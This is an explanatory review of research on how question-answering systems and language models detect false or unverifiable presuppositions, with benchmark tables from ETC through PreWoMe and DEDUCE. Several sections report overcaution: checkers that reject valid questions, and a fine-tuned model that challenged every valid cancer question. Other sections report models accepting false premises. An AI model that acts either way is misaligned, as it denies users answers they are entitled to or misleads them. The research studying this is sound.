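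The system was ETC, which Ainslie and colleagues had designed for long documents. An ordinary Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, compares every word piece with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Models of the time typically accepted at most 512 pieces. In ETC, each piece of the article attends only to its neighbours, and a small set of global tokens, about one per sentence or paragraph, carries information between distant parts of the text.

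Kim and colleagues tried two ways of adding the new information. In the flat version, they appended the presuppositions and labels to the question as extra text. In the structured version, they gave each presupposition its own global token, set to 1 or 0 according to its label. The words of each presupposition could attend only to one another and to that token.

The labels came from the plain QNLI model, which was not the best verifier. If "not verifiable" was the rarer label, that model's scores imply that only about a third of the presuppositions it marked as unverifiable were correctly labeled. The presuppositions also came straight from the generator, without the hand repairs made for the verification test.

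The table gives results on the Natural Questions development set. Average F1 is the mean of the scores for finding the paragraph with the answer and for finding the exact words. Unanswerability accuracy is the share of questions that the model correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable. Google had five annotators look for an answer to each development question, and a question counted as unanswerable if at least four of them found none.

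| Input to ETC | Average F1 | Unanswerability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and article only | 0.645 | 0.695 |
| With presuppositions (flat) | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| With labels (flat) | 0.645 | 0.687 |
| With both (flat) | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| With both (structured) | 0.649 | 0.703 |

Only the structured version improved average F1, and the gain was 0.4 percentage points. For comparison, Kim and colleagues note that ETC itself had brought a gain of about two points. Unanswerability accuracy rose by 0.8 points, or about 60 of the 7,830 development questions. In a statistical test, the confidence that this difference was real was 89%, below the usual 95%.

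Verification seems to have contributed very little. Unanswerability accuracy reached 0.702 with the presuppositions alone, and adding the verification labels raised it by at most 0.001. Using the labels alone lowered accuracy. The presuppositions may have helped simply by restating the question.

Kim and colleagues call the quality of the labels the main bottleneck. That is plausible, since a model can learn little from labels that are so often wrong. But they did not run ETC with correct labels, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it would have helped to verify presuppositions more accurately.

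They also looked at the questions on which the structured model and the original ETC disagreed. The structured model correctly switched from an answer to "Unanswerable" on 11.9% of the unanswerable questions, and from "Unanswerable" to a correct answer on 6.7% of the answerable ones. They expected this asymmetry, because an unverified presupposition is a reason not to answer. Wrong switches were about equally common in both directions (9.1% towards "Unanswerable" and 9.2% away from it).

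The model could also have just become more reluctant to answer questions of either kind. The paper does not say what the last two percentages are shares of, but they are most naturally read as shares of answerable questions and unanswerable questions, respectively. If so, the model's net shift towards "Unanswerable" was nearly as large on questions that had an answer (2.4 points) as on questions that had none (2.7 points), which is roughly what a general reluctance to answer would produce.

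In some cases, the structured model improved on the original ETC as the authors had hoped. For the query "who played david brent's girlfriend in the office", linked to a page about the British comedy's Christmas specials, the original answered "Julia Davis", who voiced a woman Brent arranges to meet. The structured model changed this to "Unanswerable", possibly because the presupposition that Brent has a girlfriend was unverified. Verified presuppositions may also have helped with "when did cricket go to 6 ball overs", for which the original model found no answer but the structured model chose the correct passage.

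The opposite happened with "what is loihi and where does it originate from". The original ETC correctly answered that Lōihi, an underwater volcano, comes from the Hawaii hotspot, but the structured model changed the answer to "Unanswerable". The generator had produced the presupposition that there is some place "it" originates from, and the verifier wrongly marked this as unverifiable. Kim and colleagues suspect that the pronoun caused the error, since the verifier was given the presupposition without the question, and so without anything to show what "it" referred to. Replacing "it" with "loihi" before the check might have kept the answer correct.

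## What later research took from the paper and what it corrected

Later researchers kept the paper's three steps but used large language models for most of the work. Wang and colleagues credit the sequence to Kim and colleagues and note that many newer methods follow it. Later researchers also changed the goal from finding unverifiable presuppositions to finding false ones.

### From unverifiable to false

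Yu and colleagues made this change explicit with CREPE, their dataset of about 8,400 Reddit questions. They described the 2021 paper as a study of presuppositions that are unverifiable in a given context, and noted that most presuppositions in Natural Questions are not false in light of general knowledge. In CREPE, a system has to detect whether a question has a false presupposition and, if it does, write out the presupposition and a correction. In the harder version, the system gets only the question and must find its own evidence. In the easier version, it also sees the Reddit reply that the annotators used.

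| What the system or person could use | Detection, macro F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "no false presupposition") | 42.9 |
| The question alone | 66.9 |
| The question and retrieved Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
| The same, with extra training on machine-labelled questions | 67.1 |
| The question and the Reddit reply | 75.6 |
| A person searching the web | 70.9 |
| A person with the Reddit reply | 85.1 |

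The best system, which searched Wikipedia, scored only 0.2 points higher than a classifier that saw only the question. Yu and colleagues attribute 86% of the false presuppositions the system missed to poor retrieval, and in about half of those cases the retrieved passages were on the wrong topic. Kim and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving the verifier a single page.

CREPE's false presuppositions also differ in kind from those in the 2021 sample, which mostly concerned whether something exists. Yu and colleagues examined 50 questions labelled as having a false presupposition and classified only 6% as assuming that something exists when it does not. In 22%, the user had assumed a false relationship between facts, often a causal one. For example, one user asked why we cannot reproduce Roman concrete in today's high-tech world, assuming that we lack the technology. According to the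 top reply, the problem is that the exact recipe is lost.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, read the 2021 paper as a study of questions with false premises. They wanted premises that anyone could recognise as false, so they had twenty people invent questions such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?" The writers then changed as few words as possible in each question to make it valid. The dataset, FalseQA, has 2,365 pairs of original and edited questions.

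Hu and colleagues thought that language models often had the knowledge to reject questions with false premises but did not use it. They asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all five compared the sizes. When the researchers asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, four of the five correctly answered no. After training on examples, one model caught 86.7% of the false-premise questions while wrongly challenging only 1.4% of general questions.

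Najoung Kim, the first author of the 2021 paper, led the team that built a third dataset, (QA)². Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, describe it as 602 real Google queries that crowdworkers answered and labelled for false assumptions. Half of its test questions contain one. Kim had therefore also moved from unverifiable presuppositions to false ones.

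### Extraction without rules

Extracting presuppositions soon became much easier. Han, Park and Lee (2023), in *PreWoMe*, credit the 2021 paper with the idea of extracting and verifying presuppositions, but use no parse trees or templates. They gave GPT-4 a few example questions with their presuppositions and asked it to write presuppositions for new questions. Of the 395 it wrote for 150 questions, 391 (99%) were valid, compared with 82.7% for the rule-based generator. Neither figure includes presuppositions that the programs missed.

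PreWoMe adds "There is a clear and single answer to the question" to every list of presuppositions, which lets it treat ambiguity as another kind of presupposition failure. For "Who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy?", GPT-4 notes that there were two wars with different winners, then writes itself an instruction to cover both. On (QA)² questions with false presuppositions, this procedure raised the overlap between GPT-4's answers and the reference answers from 22.8 to 28.3 on a 100-point scale, but only to 22.9 without the extraction step. Writing out the presuppositions therefore seems to have helped GPT-4 far more than it had helped ETC in 2021.

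The procedure also flagged questions that probably had no faults. Han and colleagues tested it on biomedical questions written by experts, which they expected to be sound. GPT-4 labeled 6.6% of them as having a false presupposition and another 18.5% as ambiguous.

Linguistic triggers now matter less for building these systems, but researchers still use them to test models. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, cite the 2021 paper among earlier work on simple questions. They wrote 1,104 German prompts, each falsely presupposing that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. The prompts used 23 triggers of seven types, in plain questions, negated questions and questions with words like "possibly".

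GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition 84% of the time, Llama 3 8B 16% and Mistral 7B 2%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for verbs such as "stop", but the plausibility of the story made at least as much difference. GPT-4o rejected 94% of false presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as a magic show, but only 74% of those about likely ones, such as a speech. A system that relies on a model's judgment may therefore miss the false presuppositions that sound most reasonable.

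### Whether the rest is fact-checking

Wang and Blanco argue that even if a language model can list a question's presuppositions, the remaining work is not ordinary fact-checking. Their example is "Why can bald people grow beards?" It is true that bald people can grow beards, but the asker wrongly assumes that head hair and facial hair are the same. No trigger introduces this assumption, and the 2021 generator would have produced only that bald people can grow beards and that there is some reason they can, both of which are true.

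Wang and Blanco tested their argument by comparing several methods. For fact verification, they had GPT-4 rewrite each question as a statement, which a specialised model called MiniCheck compared with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. For direct prompting, they asked a language model whether the question had a false assumption. Their own method has GPT-4o list "atomic assumptions", the separate things the asker seems to believe, and check each one. If any is false, the question counts as having a false assumption. This method resembles the 2021 paper's pipeline, but they do not cite that paper.

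| Method | (QA)², accuracy | CREPE, F1 | FalseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact verification, with evidence | 73.3 | 52.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o prompted directly, no evidence | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| OpenAI's o1 prompted directly, no evidence | 75.1 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o prompted directly, with evidence | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o checking atomic assumptions, with evidence | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |

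Fact verification did worst on CREPE, where many of the mistaken assumptions are implicit. On (QA)² it slightly outperformed GPT-4o prompted without evidence, so simple prompting did not beat it everywhere, as Wang and Blanco suggest. Their own method was best on CREPE and FalseQA, but direct prompting with evidence did better on (QA)². The method's clearer advantage is that it can tell the user which assumption is wrong.

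The argument about bald people shows that checking what a question states is not enough. But once a model has written out the assumption "head hair is the same as facial hair", checking it is ordinary fact-checking. Part of the difficulty is extracting the assumptions, because a program has to guess what the asker believes. Wang and Blanco found that nearly all the assumptions GPT-4o listed were valid, but they could not measure how many it missed, since nobody can say what a complete list would contain.

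Systems that check questions can also reject valid ones. Such rejections made up 87.5% of their best system's errors on FalseQA. Half the test questions are valid, so the system rejected more than a quarter of the valid questions and missed only about 4% of the questions with false premises.

### Catching more false presuppositions, rejecting more true ones

Wang and colleagues studied this problem across five model families and four sets of questions: CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth. Syn-QA² pairs each artificial question, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", with a valid one. For Cancer-Myth, a language model wrote questions from common myths about cancer, and physicians checked them. The methods ranged from simply answering the question to full pipelines such as PreWoMe.

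A language model graded each reply from 1 to 5. On questions with a false presupposition, 5 meant a clear and well-explained correction. On valid questions, 5 meant answering normally, and 1 meant telling the user that the question rested on a mistake. Wang and colleagues then weighted the two averages by how often each kind of question occurs, using their estimate that 13% of questions to chatbots have a false presupposition:

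weighted score = 0.13 × (score on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (score on valid questions)

The table gives the scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without outside documents, calculated from the published distributions of grades.

| Method | False-presupposition questions | Valid questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
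| Extract presuppositions, then fact-check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| First ask whether there is a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Direct answering left most of the false presuppositions uncorrected, but only the tuned prompt had a higher weighted score, and the difference was negligible. The trade-off was milder on the real questions in CREPE, where PreWoMe raised the share of top grades from 70% to 71% on questions with false presuppositions and lowered it from 100% to 95% on valid ones. The grades don't reflect whether the answer to a valid question is correct, so the weighted score measures how well a system decides when to object, not how well it answers questions overall.

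Wang and colleagues also repeated the FalseQA training recipe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. After training for Cancer-Myth, the model wrongly challenged every valid cancer question in the test. The valid questions in its training data came from a general question-answering set, so it may have learned to reject questions about cancer rather than questions with false premises.

To find the cause of the trade-off, Wang and colleagues tested the fact-checking step separately, on presuppositions that people had written or checked.

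| Gemini 3 Flash as fact-checker | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, from memory | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer-Myth, with web search | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA², from memory | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA², with web search | 94% | 76% |

The 2021 verifiers probably had the opposite fault, accepting most of the presuppositions they should have rejected. Asking Gemini to reason before deciding did not help, because Gemini then accepted fewer true presuppositions in every setting.

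The instructions may be partly responsible, because they allowed only "true" or "false" as a reply. Without an equivalent of the 2021 system's "could not verify", the model may have labelled some unverifiable presuppositions as false.

The Cancer-Myth figures may also exaggerate the problem. One of the researchers listed the presuppositions of the valid questions and assumed they were all true, without checking them medically. In one question, an oncologist has recommended that a pregnant patient end her pregnancy before breast cancer treatment. The researcher recorded the presupposition as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment". Without the patient's circumstances, this is a doubtful general claim that a checker could reasonably reject. Syn-QA² avoids this flaw because its facts come from a database, but Gemini still rejected about a quarter of its true presuppositions.

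### How much a wrong objection costs

Even a fairly accurate checker can reject many valid questions, because wrongly rejecting one presupposition is enough to reject the whole question. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true presuppositions, and a valid question has five, which is about how many GPT-4o listed per question for Wang and Blanco. If the errors are independent, all five pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the checker rejects about 41% of valid questions. It would reject fewer if errors tended to occur together.

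Wrong objections count heavily in the weighted score because valid questions are so common. If 13% of questions are invalid, a system must gain 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, points on those for each point it loses on valid ones. PreWoMe lost 1.36 points on the valid Cancer-Myth questions, so it needed to gain 9.1 on the rest, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

This conclusion depends on the share of questions that have a false presupposition, which may well be higher for medical questions. On the Cancer-Myth scores above, PreWoMe would score higher than direct answering if that share were more than about 37%.

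The formula counts a point on either kind of question equally, but a patient who keeps a false belief about treatment may be harmed more than one who reads an unnecessary correction. If a point on the false-presupposition questions counted four times as much, PreWoMe would come out slightly ahead even at 13%. But wrongly telling a patient that a sound medical belief is mistaken could also do harm, so the choice of method depends on the setting.

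### Recent models

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, question false assumptions more often. They used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each claim into five queries, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for it. The models were GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 8B and 32B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, as they stood in December 2025.

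With reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. These figures are averages over all five kinds of query, including the neutral ones, which presuppose nothing. For the most forceful demands, the range was 37% to 70%, although a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions rather than simply overlooking the mistake.

Reasoning made Qwen 3 8B better at challenging false claims (from 55% to 67%) but worse at agreeing with true ones (from 77% to 70%), a trade-off similar to the one Wang and colleagues found. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

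In Wang and colleagues' tests, the newer Gemini 3 Flash handled false presuppositions much worse in questions about cancer than in search queries. When it answered directly and without outside documents, it ignored or reinforced false presuppositions in 15% of the (QA)² questions that contained them, compared with 24% for Syn-QA², 26% for CREPE and 69% for Cancer-Myth.

Researchers are still building systems with much the same three steps. In August 2026 a different group, Wang, Sun and colleagues, presented DEDUCE in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, which does not cite the 2021 paper. DEDUCE splits a query into separate factual claims, checks whether each is true and whether any contradict one another, plans a correction, and then answers. During planning, one role drafts a strategy, another criticises it, and a third settles any disagreement. On FalseQA, a version of DEDUCE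 trained to follow these steps reduced the share of faulty questions that misled Llama 3.1 8B from 55% to 21%.

DEDUCE's two main measures of robustness, how often a query misleads the model and how often the model corrects the query, cover only queries with errors. The test data included 213 valid FalseQA questions, but the main results include no separate score for them. A system could therefore also object to every valid question without doing worse on either measure.
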